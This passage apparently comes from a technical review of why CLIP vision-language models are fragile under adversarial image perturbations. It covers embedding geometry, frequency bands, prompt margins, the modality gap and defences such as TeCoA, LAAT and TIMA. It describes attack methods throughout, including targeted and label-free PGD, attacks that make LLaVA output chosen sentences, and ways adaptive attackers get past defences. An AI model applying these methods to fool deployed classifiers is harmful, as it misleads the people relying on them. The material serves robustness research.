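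The ratio could also fall because attacks lengthen the encoder's output, even if noise moved the embedding just as far. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence against this explanation. It replaces the ratio with 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and noisy embeddings, averaged over several draws of noise, which ignores length. The paper's text says a high score indicates an attacked image and credits Xing and colleagues with that observation, although they found the reverse under small noise. Its formula, however, applies the strongest counterattack to the images with the lowest scores. Adding this score to the earlier defence raised clean accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2%, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 21.4% to 23.4%. Both would be unlikely to improve if low scores marked clean images, so false stability probably holds for direction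 as well as for raw distance.

Wu and colleagues reported the opposite in 2021, that attacked images react more to small noise than clean ones do. According to Xing and colleagues, that work used adversarially trained networks, whose embeddings move much less. An attack on such a network may push an image only just across the boundary, where a little noise can push it back. The same attack on the original CLIP can push the image well past the boundary. This would reconcile the two findings, but confirming it would require running the same noise test on both kinds of network.

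### Why noise rarely changes the label

A movement of 30% turns an embedding by about 17 degrees. In the previous section's example, an image with a margin of 0.01 reached the boundary after less than one degree. Random noise can therefore move an embedding about twenty times the distance needed to reach the boundary, yet the label usually stays the same.

It survives because only movement toward a boundary can change a label. A ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 entries, so if it moves a distance of 0.3 in a random direction, the component of that movement along any fixed direction is typically about $0.3/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.013$. That is close to the boundary distance of 0.014 in the example, so noise of this strength should flip some labels with very small margins and leave most others unchanged. Real noise won't move embeddings in perfectly random directions, but the estimate gives the right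 order of magnitude.

Random noise of up to 4/255 flips some labels, even though average accuracy barely changes. Accuracy falls from 85.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10 but rises from 42.6% to 53.2% on the satellite images of EuroSAT, where the noise corrects some wrong labels.

An attack moves the embedding farther than random noise of the same size, and in a different direction. The effects of random pixel changes on the margin mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes have effects that add up. The attacker doesn't need to know where the decision boundaries are. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an attack that uses no labels or class prompts and only tries to make the new embedding as dissimilar as possible from the old one. With 50 steps at 4/255, it reduced the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 63.9% to 0.1%.

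This is probably the most informative result about movement, because it shows that moving an embedding far enough from its starting point takes it out of its class, even when the attack doesn't target a particular prompt. The encoder must be very sensitive in some directions for a change of 4/255 to move the embedding that far.

### Where attacked images land

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, until it runs out of steps, so attacked embeddings should end up well beyond the boundary. A result from Xing and colleagues fits this. When they attacked images at 1/255 and then added random noise four times as large, accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%. If the attacked embeddings lay just across the boundary, the noise should have brought many more of them back.

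Gradient steps move attacked embeddings much more effectively than random noise does. At the highest threshold in the table, where nearly every image gets a counterattack, accuracy reaches 44.5% on attacked images and falls to 47.8% on clean ones. The counterattack's two gradient steps use no label, yet they almost eliminate the accuracy gap between attacked and clean images. Attacked embeddings, like clean ones, are therefore stable against noise but easy to move with a gradient.

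Zhang and colleagues examined one attacked image in detail, a photograph of a valley altered so that CLIP labeled it "stupa", a kind of Buddhist monument. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet class names and 10,000 other words by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the image's, for both the clean and attacked versions. For the clean photograph, similarity declined smoothly down the ranking. For the attacked one, the wrong labels at the top had abnormally high similarities, and the image matched "stupa" better than an ordinary photograph matches its correct label.

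This is a single image, but they also attacked 512 ImageNet images and measured how similar each embedding was to the blank prompt "a photo of a." The distributions of similarity were clearly different for clean and attacked images. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was several orders of magnitude larger than the divergence between the pixels of the same images, estimated with a generative model. Attacks that barely change an image's pixels can thus move its embedding to where those of natural photographs seldom lie. Zhang and colleagues also plotted 30 CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions, where the clean and attacked embeddings formed separate clusters, but such plots distort distances and are weak evidence on their own.

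An attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance. Such a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen text instead of raising it for the correct one:

$$L_{\text{target}}=-\log\frac{e^{\,z\cdot t_{\text{target}}/T}}{\sum_{c}e^{\,z\cdot t_c/T}},$$

where $z$ is the image embedding and $T$ is the temperature. The chosen text only has to beat the alternatives, so its cosine similarity with the image can stay far below 1.

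Targeted attacks work well, but the experiments cover only a small part of the possible prompts. Nie and colleagues ran three versions at 4/255, and each left CLIP with 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet, though this doesn't measure how often CLIP chose the attacker's label. Schlarmann and colleagues provide better evidence of that kind of control because they made LLaVA output chosen sentences, but their attacks also worked through a language model. Nie and colleagues also used an attack that replaces one object with another, such as a sheep with a dog. They computed it on a CLIP encoder at 16/255, a much more visible change, and LLaVA then captioned only 21.3% of the images correctly. These results make it plausible that small perturbations can match an image to almost any short text, but a proper test would draw the target texts at random from a large vocabulary.

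### Which frequencies carry the movement

Any image is a sum of low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly and form broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency patterns, which vary quickly and form edges, texture and grain. A low-pass filter blurs the image by keeping only the low frequencies.

Nie and colleagues applied increasingly strong low-pass filters to clean, randomly noised and attacked versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, and measured the cosine similarity between each image's embeddings before and after filtering. As the filters got stronger, the embeddings of clean and noised images moved gradually from their original positions, while those of attacked images moved abruptly, even when the attack budget was only 1/255.

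The difference is large enough to detect attacks. With a moderate filter, Nie and colleagues treat an image as attacked if the similarity drops below 0.85, a turn of about 32 degrees. On all 15 datasets where they report this figure, comparing the similarities of a random clean image and a random attacked image correctly identifies the attacked one more than 95% of the time.

Attacked images are now the less stable ones, but this doesn't contradict false stability, because noise and blur affect a perturbation differently. Noise adds to the perturbation and leaves it in place, while blur removes most of it, including whatever kept the embedding in the wrong class. Strong noise could also disrupt the perturbation, which may explain why attacked images move so much once the noise is strong.

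Nie and colleagues attribute all this to a bias in CLIP toward middle and high frequencies. Part of their evidence is that about 90% of the energy in the loss gradient lies in those frequencies. That share doesn't by itself show a strong preference, because there are far more high frequencies than low ones. Their default filter, a circle with a radius of 40, covers 10% of the frequencies in an image 224 pixels wide and 4.5% in one 336 pixels wide.

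| Encoder | Image width | Gradient energy in low frequencies | Share of frequencies within radius 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 336 | 5.2% | 4.5% |

If "low frequency" here means the frequencies within that radius, the gradient is spread almost evenly over all frequencies. CLIP would then be about as sensitive to fine detail as to coarse structure. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so an encoder that reacts about equally to every frequency is very sensitive to patterns that such photographs contain only faintly.

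Their attacks on separate frequency bands are more direct evidence. They used PGD to move the embedding as far as possible while restricting the perturbation to one band. Low-frequency perturbations moved it little, especially below 4/255, and higher-frequency ones moved it a lot. A low-frequency attack needed about 16/255 to have the same effect as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the picture. Some of this eightfold difference may again come from the number of frequencies available, because the lowest band they mention, up to a radius of 30, contains less than 6% of them and gives the attacker far fewer patterns to combine.

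They also derive that an effective attack must move opposite to the direction that would make an image consistent with its blurred copy. The derivation assumes that the perturbation consists almost entirely of high frequencies, so it can't explain why attacks concentrate in those frequencies.

Plain low-pass filtering raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from about 1% to 34.5% over 16 datasets, so the high-frequency part of an ordinary perturbation causes much of the accuracy loss. But accuracy on clean images was 56.7% after the same filtering, so some of the attack's effect remains after filtering.

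CLIP can also be fooled without high-frequency changes. Nie and colleagues tried an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image along smooth curves, and it reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.2%. Their defence raised it only to 3.7%, because blurring leaves such changes intact. The attack doesn't restrict each pixel to a small change, so it doesn't show that tiny low-frequency changes are enough to fool CLIP.

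The frequency analysis thus locates much of the local instability that ordinary attacks exploit, but doesn't explain how it arose. Nie and colleagues cite earlier findings that convolutional networks rely on high frequencies, so the pattern is unlikely to be unique to CLIP.

### Attackers who know about the defence

All these signatures come from attacks that targeted CLIP without trying to evade a defence. An attacker who knows about a defence can search for a perturbation that changes the label and also avoids detection. If such perturbations are easy to find, false stability and sensitivity to blur are characteristic of standard attacks but not of every image that fools CLIP.

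Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the counterattack. They describe how an informed attacker could approximate the counterattack with a single step and take gradients through it, but give no results. Even an uninformed attacker may break the defence. Nie and colleagues measured 0.0% to 0.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, depending on the type of dataset, while Jiang and colleagues report about 22% for the same defence, attack and budget. Some of the disagreement may come from the models, since Nie and colleagues used ViT-B/16 and the clean scores of Jiang and colleagues match those of the smaller ViT-B/32.

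Nie and colleagues' defence pulls a suspicious image's embedding toward that of its blurred copy and away from its current position. It scores much higher, but some of its scores are implausibly high. On photographs of aircraft, the defended model classifies 22.7% of clean images correctly and 31.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker who took the defence into account could always leave the image unchanged. The excess probably arises because PGD uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation then carries information about that label, and a defence that reverses it can recover an answer CLIP would not have given by itself.

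Zhang and colleagues have since retested their defence, which moves the embedding toward the blank prompt. Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, left the simpler version with 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A version that uses a generative model kept nearly 60% accuracy on average over 13 datasets under the same attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% when the attacker used an approximate gradient to get past the defence.

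## Small margins between class prompts

CLIP gives different class prompts very similar embeddings, and an image's similarity to the correct prompt often exceeds its similarity to the best wrong one by only about a hundredth. These small margins seem to account for only part of CLIP's fragility, though they could mean that its image embeddings lie right beside the boundaries between classes, where a slight push changes the label. The similarity of the prompts is a poor explanation for the small margins, although Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* that it puts the prompts closer to the decision boundary and so leaves more room for attacks.

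### Measured similarities and margins

Li and colleagues used five versions of CLIP's text encoder to encode the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. The middle column gives the average cosine similarity between two class prompts, and the last column gives the average after Li and colleagues spread the prompts apart with a method described below.

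| Version of CLIP | Original prompts | Spread prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 0.700 | 0.238 |
| RN50x16 | 0.710 | 0.253 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.779 | 0.199 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.761 | 0.195 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.746 | 0.222 |

Random Wikipedia sentences also had a high average similarity, so the shared template is not the main reason for the high values. CLIP's text encoder seems to put most English text into a fairly narrow range of directions.

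Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured the margins for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100. Over a sample of 15 classes, images had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with their correct prompt and 0.20 with the prompts in general. The correct prompt's median margin over the most similar wrong prompt was 0.005.

That median appears to include images that CLIP misclassifies without any attack, because much of the distribution lies below zero. An attacker doesn't need to flip those, so the typical margin among correctly classified images is a fairer measure of how easily an attack succeeds. *TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% accuracy for the same model on CIFAR-100. If the margins follow a bell curve with a median of 0.005 and 62.3% of them above zero, a rough estimate of that typical margin is 0.013.

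Margins also depend on which other prompts are in the list, since each added prompt may score close to the correct one. Ren and colleagues first had CLIP classify insect pictures using only five insect classes, and it got 81.2% right. When they added the other 95 class names, accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%. Accuracy on flowers fell by only about half a point on average as the list grew. They also searched a dictionary for the most confusing additions to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points, although the images were unchanged. CLIP's margins are evidently small enough that badly chosen prompts can make many correct predictions wrong.

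### How far the boundaries are

At the average similarity of 0.779, two prompts lie 0.665 apart. An image embedding with a margin of 0.013 is then about 0.020 from the boundary (0.013 divided by 0.665). The highest-scoring wrong class is usually related to the correct one and has a more similar prompt. If the similarity between the two prompts is 0.9, they lie 0.447 apart and the boundary is 0.029 away. To reach the boundary, the embedding would have to rotate by 1.1 degrees in the first case and 1.7 degrees in the second.

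This is a short distance compared with how far embeddings move. The previous section estimated that random noise of up to 4/255 moves a typical clean embedding by nearly 0.3, though mostly in directions that don't affect the classification. An attack that moved it equally far, but straight toward the boundary, would cross one ten times as far away as these. Real attacks may not be able to aim that precisely, but they also move the embedding farther than noise does.

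A tenfold increase would bring the margin to 0.13, but in Ren and colleagues' figures, the correct prompt scores only about 0.06 higher than even an average wrong one. So if the encoder remains this sensitive, choosing more distinct classes can't plausibly protect CLIP at 4/255, though it might help at a much smaller perturbation budget.

### Why similar prompts need not mean close boundaries

The average similarity of 0.78 comes almost entirely from what the prompts have in common, which cancels when CLIP compares them. To see how much this matters, let $\bar t$ be the average of the $N$ prompt embeddings and write each prompt as $t_i=\bar t+r_i$. The remainders $r_i$ sum to zero, which means that

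$$\sum_{i\neq j} r_i\cdot r_j=-\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2 .$$

If the remainders have about the same length, their average cosine similarity is therefore $-1/(N-1)$, or about −0.01 for 100 classes. Li and colleagues compare CLIP's prompts with an artificial set of class vectors placed as far apart as possible, whose average is also −0.01. Subtracting the average prompt thus lowers CLIP's average similarity from 0.78 to about the lowest attainable value without changing any predicted labels, on clean or attacked images.

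Stretching the remainders changes nothing either. If someone multiplies every $r_i$ by 2, each margin doubles and so does the distance between each pair of prompts:

$$\frac{z\cdot(2r_i-2r_j)}{\lVert 2r_i-2r_j\rVert}=\frac{z\cdot(r_i-r_j)}{\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert}.$$

The boundaries do not move. The direction of $r_i-r_j$ for particular pairs of classes can matter, as can how well the image embeddings align with it. An average over all pairs of prompts contains no information about the images.

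Larger margins can be just as uninformative. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* argues that its defence improves robustness partly because it enlarges the margins. One step projects the image embedding onto the main directions that the prompts span. If the projection kept every direction the prompts span, it would remove only the part of the embedding at right angles to every prompt, which doesn't affect any score. Scaling the shortened embedding back to length 1 would then multiply all of an image's similarities by the same factor, so its margins would grow but its label would stay the same. The actual defence drops some directions and compares several views of each image, so it may well help for other reasons.

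### Spreading the prompts during training

Li and colleagues found that close prompts cause problems, but in a method that doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. The method, LAAT, trains a separate image network on perturbed images to match its outputs to CLIP's text vectors.

They first trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The training objective was to make each output as similar as possible to the correct class vector. With CLIP's prompts as class vectors, accuracy rose very slowly and was still far behind after 200 passes through the data. With the artificial, widely spaced vectors, training worked normally. But those vectors carry no meaning, so a network trained on them can't recognize a new class from its name. Li and colleagues therefore designed an expansion algorithm that spreads CLIP's prompts while keeping related classes near each other:

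1. Average the prompt embeddings and scale the result to length 1. This gives the centre of the cluster.
2. Measure the angle $\phi_i$ between each prompt and the centre, and let $\phi_0$ be the largest.
3. Replace each angle by $\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_0}$, moving the prompt directly away from the centre.

The farthest prompt ends up at a right angle to the centre, and the others spread over the half-sphere in between. For ViT-B/32, the average similarities imply that a typical prompt's angle from the centre grows from about 28 to 63 degrees. The algorithm stops at a right angle because prompts pushed any farther could meet prompts pushed out from the opposite side of the centre.

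With expanded prompts, the ResNet-18 became almost as robust as with the artificial vectors. Li and colleagues then tested each part of LAAT on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 whose test classes don't appear in training. A small convolutional network chose among five new classes, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

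| Training | Clean | Attacked | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 41.9% | 27.9% | 67% |
| Expanded prompts | 47.0% | 32.7% | 70% |
| Expanded prompts and cross-entropy | 54.0% | 37.7% | 70% |
| The same with a smoothness loss | 55.6% | 40.1% | 72% |

Expansion alone raised robust accuracy by 4.8 points, but it also raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points. If the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack had remained at 67%, robust accuracy would still have risen by 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from the network learning the classes better. These robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high, since AutoAttack reduced the complete method's score from 40.1% to 36.5%.

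One simple explanation for the trouble with close prompts is that the training objective rewards similarity to the correct prompt and ignores the wrong ones. A network that gave every image the same output, at the centre of the ViT-B/16 prompts, would have an average similarity of 0.87 out of a possible 1, so learning to tell the classes apart could improve its score only slightly. After expansion, the same network would score only 0.45.

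The third row of the table, where Li and colleagues replaced the objective with a cross-entropy loss, fits this explanation. That loss only requires an image to be more similar to the correct prompt than to the others. The average similarity to the correct prompt fell from 0.455 to 0.205, yet both accuracies rose. CLIP's contrastive loss also compares each correct text with wrong ones, so this problem shouldn't arise in CLIP's training. LAAT shows that closely spaced prompts can hamper one way of training a robust network, but not that they make the original CLIP fragile.

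### Do close prompts explain TeCoA's failure?

Li and colleagues suggest that close prompts may also explain why TeCoA fails at larger perturbation budgets. TeCoA, a 2022 method, continues training CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images but leaves the prompts unchanged. It originally used a budget of 1/255. When Li and colleagues retrained it at 8/255 and attacked it at the same budget, the resulting ViT-B/32 had an accuracy of 1.5% on STL-10 and 3.0% on Caltech101, a set of 101 mostly distinct kinds of object. A ViT-B/32 trained with LAAT had accuracies of 41.1% and 34.4%.

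The gap is large, but the two models differ in more than the spacing of their prompts. LAAT used its own image network, trained with a recipe developed for robust vision transformers, a different loss and the extra smoothness term. Li and colleagues did not test these parts separately at this scale because they lacked the computing power. Their explanation also fits TeCoA's loss poorly. That loss is a cross-entropy over similarities, so the component shared by all prompts cancels, and the low temperature magnifies the small remaining differences.

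The retrained encoder in Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison stays fairly robust at 4/255, half that budget, with CLIP's ordinary, closely spaced prompts. This is evidence against the suggestion, at least for perturbations of that size.

Ma and colleagues trained both methods at 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaged the results over 14 datasets. Under attack at 8/255, LAAT kept 11.7% accuracy and TeCoA 8.4%. But at 1/255 LAAT kept 26.1% and TeCoA 28.0%, and LAAT's accuracy on clean images was six points lower. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss on clean images to the expansion, which they say damages the relationships CLIP had learned between similar classes.

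These robust accuracies may be too high because the attack seems to have been weak. The undefended CLIP still classified 31.4% of STL-10 images correctly at 8/255, although the same model's accuracy fell almost to zero in Malik and colleagues' tests at half that budget. Ma and colleagues also report that CLIP's accuracy on pictures of food rose from 4.0% to 10.1% when the budget grew from 1/255 to 8/255. A competent attack would never do worse with a larger budget, since every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.

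### Margins and similar classes in TIMA

After attacking a TeCoA-trained CLIP at 8/255, Ma and colleagues also compared each image's final margin with the similarity between the correct prompt and the strongest wrong one. The correlation was −0.685, which they read as evidence that attacks hurt similar classes most.

Ma and colleagues define the margin as the wrong prompt's score minus the correct one's, the reverse of the usual definition, so their negative correlation means that the wrong class wins by less when the two classes are similar. This is roughly what we would expect from the geometry, because the difference between two scores can't exceed the distance between the two prompts' embeddings. The result concerns how far past the boundary attacked images end up, not which images were easiest to push across.

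Their better argument for larger margins comes from comparing attacks of different strengths. During TeCoA training, raising the attack budget above 1/255 reduced the margin by a fairly constant extra amount. If an attack subtracts a roughly fixed amount, a model that starts with a larger margin should withstand attacks more often. They prove a version of this for encoders whose sensitivity is bounded and changes slowly. But the amount subtracted depends on the encoder's gradient, so larger margins help only if training doesn't increase the gradient proportionally.

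TIMA, their training method, pursues larger margins in two ways. One part spreads the prompts while trying to preserve CLIP's predictions on clean images. The other trains the image encoder to win by a wider margin over wrong classes that are easily confused with the correct one. Adding each part separately to TeCoA gave these accuracies at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet |
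|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 7.1% | 4.0% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| With spread prompts | 23.6% | 14.1% | 49.0% | 5.6% |
| With wider image margins | 31.6% | 17.4% | 67.1% | 12.8% |
| With both | 32.5% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 10.2% |

Spreading the prompts barely changed clean accuracy on these datasets, so the gain here isn't just a by-product of better classification, as it mostly was in LAAT. If the numbers held up under a stronger attack, they would be good evidence that prompt positions matter during adversarial training. But the margin part, which acts on the image encoder, helped more on all four datasets.

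In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues came closer to testing the small-margin explanation by training CLIP only on clean images, once with TeCoA's loss and once with TIMA. Under perturbations of 1/255, average accuracy was 0.9% with TeCoA's loss and 11.7% with TIMA. On STL-10, it was 5.1% with TeCoA's loss and 37.7% with TIMA. Wider margins can apparently provide some robustness to very small perturbations, although the model trained with TIMA still misclassified nearly nine in ten images on average. The training also changed the image encoder, so it may have reduced how far the embeddings move.

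### Does contrastive training already enlarge the margins?

If small margins were the problem, one might expect CLIP's own training to have worked on it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *MF-CLIP*, point out that the contrastive loss depends only on differences between similarities. For image $i$, with $h_{ij}$ as its similarity to caption $j$, the loss is

$$\log\sum_{j} e^{-(h_{ii}-h_{ij})/\tau}.$$

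Each difference $h_{ii}-h_{ij}$ is the margin over one wrong caption, so CLIP's training reduces the loss by enlarging these margins.

Once a margin reaches several hundredths, training does little to widen it further. At a temperature of 0.01, a wrong caption that trails the correct one by 0.05 adds only about 0.7% as much to the sum in the loss, and one that trails by 0.1 adds practically nothing. The loss also covers only the captions in the batch, which will seldom include the similar captions that a particular classification task must distinguish.

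*MF-CLIP* similarly argues that training on 400 million varied image-text pairs can leave poor margins between classes within a narrow subject. In its two-dimensional plot of 37 pet breeds, CLIP's image embeddings form separate clusters for cats and dogs, but the breeds within each cluster lie close together.

*MF-CLIP* measures how well perturbations computed on CLIP fool other networks, not how easily CLIP itself is fooled. These perturbations fooled other networks less often than perturbations computed on ImageNet-trained models did. After CLIP was fine-tuned to widen its margins, perturbations computed on it fooled other networks much more often.

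### Changing only the words

Changing the prompts while keeping the image encoder fixed isolates the prompts' effect. A given pixel change then moves the image embedding exactly as far as before, and only the decision boundaries can shift. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, tested six prompt templates on ViT-B/32 against a 100-step PGD attack and averaged the results over 11 datasets. Their default image encoder had already undergone TeCoA training, which explains why it kept any accuracy under attack.

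Robust accuracy was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a" before the class name, 9.97% with the class name alone, 9.40% with random digits before it and 8.53% with random letters. Even gibberish lowered accuracy by only about two points. The attacks also transferred well between wordings. When the attacker and the model used different sensible templates, robust accuracy was less than one point above its lowest value, so the perturbations evidently don't depend on the exact position of the class boundaries.

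Learned prompts made a bigger difference. Li, Guan and colleagues replaced the words before the class name with a single trainable vector and tuned it on labelled, perturbed images. At a perturbation size of 4/255, this raised robust accuracy by 8.5 points on average and clean accuracy by 13 points. Their most effective setting raised them by 16.7 and 26.4 points. The encoder was frozen, so the whole improvement must have come from moving the boundaries between classes. The learned vector can move these boundaries, even though every class shares it, because it doesn't shift every prompt's embedding in the same way.

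*MoAPT* (2025) builds on this method and finds that several learned prompts improve robustness more than one longer prompt. Two or four prompts of 16 vectors were about four points more robust on average than a single prompt of the same total length.

These gains show that badly placed boundaries limit how well a robust encoder performs, but not that better prompts would make the original encoder robust. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) does report a considerable improvement over CLIP with handwritten prompts on eight datasets, along with a trade-off between robustness and generalization. The significance of any such result depends on whether the attacker recomputed the perturbations for the new prompts. Li, Guan and colleagues found that tuning a prompt on a fixed set of perturbed images worked much less well than recomputing the perturbations at every step,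 so a prompt that resists old attacks may still fail against new ones.

### A few very different classes

If small margins were the main problem, CLIP should do much better when it only has to choose among a few unrelated classes. Results at 1/255 partly fit this prediction. Under PGD, the undefended CLIP in the *Cross-Modality Alignment* paper kept 14.7% accuracy on Caltech101 but 0.0% on car models and aircraft types, which are much harder to tell apart. STL-10 also held up better than most datasets in the earlier tests. EuroSAT did not hold up better, even though it has only ten classes, but CLIP misclassifies most of its clean images, so its margins there are probably small.

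The advantage disappears with even a small perturbation, since the larger ViT-L/14 scored zero on STL-10 at 2/255. Some STL-10 classes are similar, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, but a score of zero means that the model also misclassified every ship and aeroplane.

Larger margins thus seem to raise the budget an attacker needs by only a small factor, as the first-order formula for $\varepsilon^{*}$ predicts. If a typical CIFAR-100 image changed label at a third of a brightness step, an image with five times the margin would change at less than two steps. Nobody seems to have measured these minimum budgets for CLIP and compared them with the margins, although the experiment would be simple.

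Grouping classes more broadly doesn't protect CLIP either, even after adversarial training. Dong and colleagues merged ImageNet classes into their parent categories, so that horses and zebras both count as equines. They then attacked three retrained versions of CLIP on these categories, and all three had poor robust accuracy. The merged list is still long and many of its categories resemble each other, so this is a weaker test than a choice between a dog and an aeroplane. The best evidence for that kind of choice is the zero on STL-10.

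## The gap between image and text embeddings

An image that CLIP classifies correctly often has a cosine similarity below 0.3 with its class prompt, while two unrelated prompts have a much higher similarity. Several papers name this separation between images and texts, called the modality gap, as a cause of CLIP's fragility. There is good evidence that a wide gap makes CLIP more sensitive to noise in the text embeddings. There is almost no evidence that it makes CLIP more vulnerable to attacks on pixels, and the best-studied way of closing the gap provably leaves such attacks just as effective.

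### How wide the gap is

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They encoded 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately, and found the two averages 0.82 apart. For comparison, two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart. Models that pair text with videos or medical images also have a gap.

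The gap exists before training begins. A deep network with random weights produces outputs that all point in nearly the same direction. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between an untrained ResNet's outputs for different photographs. Different random weights give a different direction, even with the same architecture and the same pictures. CLIP uses separate networks for images and text, so their embeddings start out as two tight clusters in different places.

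In trained models, the gap is mostly one large offset. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, pooled the image and text embeddings of several CLIP and SigLIP models and found the single direction in which they vary most. That direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Subtracting each set's average removes the offset, but the two sets still had different distributions in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

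### Why training leaves the gap open

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how the gap between image and text embeddings can persist after training, even though the contrastive loss favors placing each image close to its own caption.

Their account starts from the two tight clusters. In the loss, each image divides a total weight of 1 among the captions and gives more to the closer ones. Let $S_i$ be the total weight that caption $i$ receives from all the images, which is 1 on average. If the clusters are small compared with the distance between them, a training step moves the caption's embedding $t_i$ by roughly a positive multiple of

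$$(1-S_i)(\mu_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{txt}}),\qquad S_i\approx 1+\frac{2}{\tau}(\mu_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{txt}})\cdot(t_i-\mu_{\text{txt}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ are the averages of the two sets and $\tau$ is the temperature. A caption that lies slightly closer to the images than the other captions do receives more than its share of the weight, so $S_i$ exceeds 1 and the step pushes the caption back. A caption slightly farther away moves closer. The same happens to the images, and both clusters flatten until they hardly vary in the direction of the gap.

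All images then have the same coordinate $a$ in that direction, and all captions have the same coordinate $b$. A caption's own image attracts it with a force proportional to $a-b$, while all the images together repel it with a force proportional to $(a-b)(1+S_i)/2$. If every $S_i$ has settled at 1, the two forces cancel. Training then stops changing the gap but continues to match images with captions in all the other directions. The loss can still fall almost to zero, since it mainly requires each caption to be closer to its own image than to other images. The final gap is perpendicular to the differences between images and to the differences between captions.

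This depends on the temperature. In simulations that moved the embeddings directly, without an encoder, Chowers and colleagues found that the gap stayed open at a temperature of 0.1 but closed at 1 and above. Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures. The gap shrank considerably or closed at 0.1 and 1, but not at lower temperatures.

The two papers disagree about what happens when there is no gap at the start. In the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, a gap that began at zero stayed at zero. Liang and colleagues trained small CLIP models on MS-COCO and, in some of them, rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training. Training widened the gap from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated models and from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary ones. Real training can therefore create a gap as well as preserve an existing one.

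Liang and colleagues suspect that captions that fit another image better than their own cause the gap. In their simulation of six image-text pairs, two of them mismatched this way, the loss was lower when image and text embeddings stayed some distance apart. This was no longer true once they removed the mismatch. Chowers and colleagues simulated only captions that matched their images perfectly, which may be why the simulations didn't produce a gap when they started without one.

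### Why a wide gap amplifies text noise

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an image keeps the same nearest text when random noise changes the text embeddings. The image embedding stays fixed, so this measure differs from robust accuracy.

Take an image embedding $z$ and two texts $t_1$ and $t_2$ with midpoint $m$. The image is closer to $t_1$ as long as

$$(z-m)\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0 .$$

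Now add noise to the texts. The theorem assumes that the noise averages zero, is equally strong in every direction and leaves the midpoint where it was. If it changes $t_1-t_2$ by a random vector $\eta$, the left side becomes

$$(z-m)\cdot(t_1-t_2)+(z-m)\cdot\eta .$$

The added term has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\lVert z-m\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of a text embedding. This standard deviation grows with the distance between the image and the texts because noise tilts the boundary around the midpoint, which moves the boundary most at points far from the midpoint.

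Closing the gap means shifting the image embeddings toward the text embeddings, or vice versa. The theorem also assumes that the gap is perpendicular to $t_1-t_2$, so this shift doesn't change the first term, but it shortens $z-m$ and so reduces the noise term. Suppose the first term is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.005. With Gaussian noise, an image's nearest text changes 12% of the time if the image is at a distance of 1.2 from the midpoint, and 6% of the time if the distance is 0.9.

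The benefit depends on comparing embeddings by straight-line distance, as Chowers and colleagues do. If CLIP ranked the noisy texts by dot product without scaling them back to length 1, the noise would contribute $z\cdot\eta$ to the comparison. That term doesn't depend on the gap, so shifting the texts would not help.

### Tests with noise, rounding and new wording

Chowers and colleagues propose a correction that requires no training. They compute the vector from the average text embedding to the average image embedding, remove its components along the directions in which the texts vary, and add the remainder to every text embedding. This shift brings the texts closer to the images and is at right angles to the differences between texts.

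In one study, researchers added random noise to the text embeddings of several CLIP and SigLIP models, 100 times for each setting. As they closed the gap between image and text embeddings, more images kept the same nearest text despite the noise, and accuracy without noise did not change.

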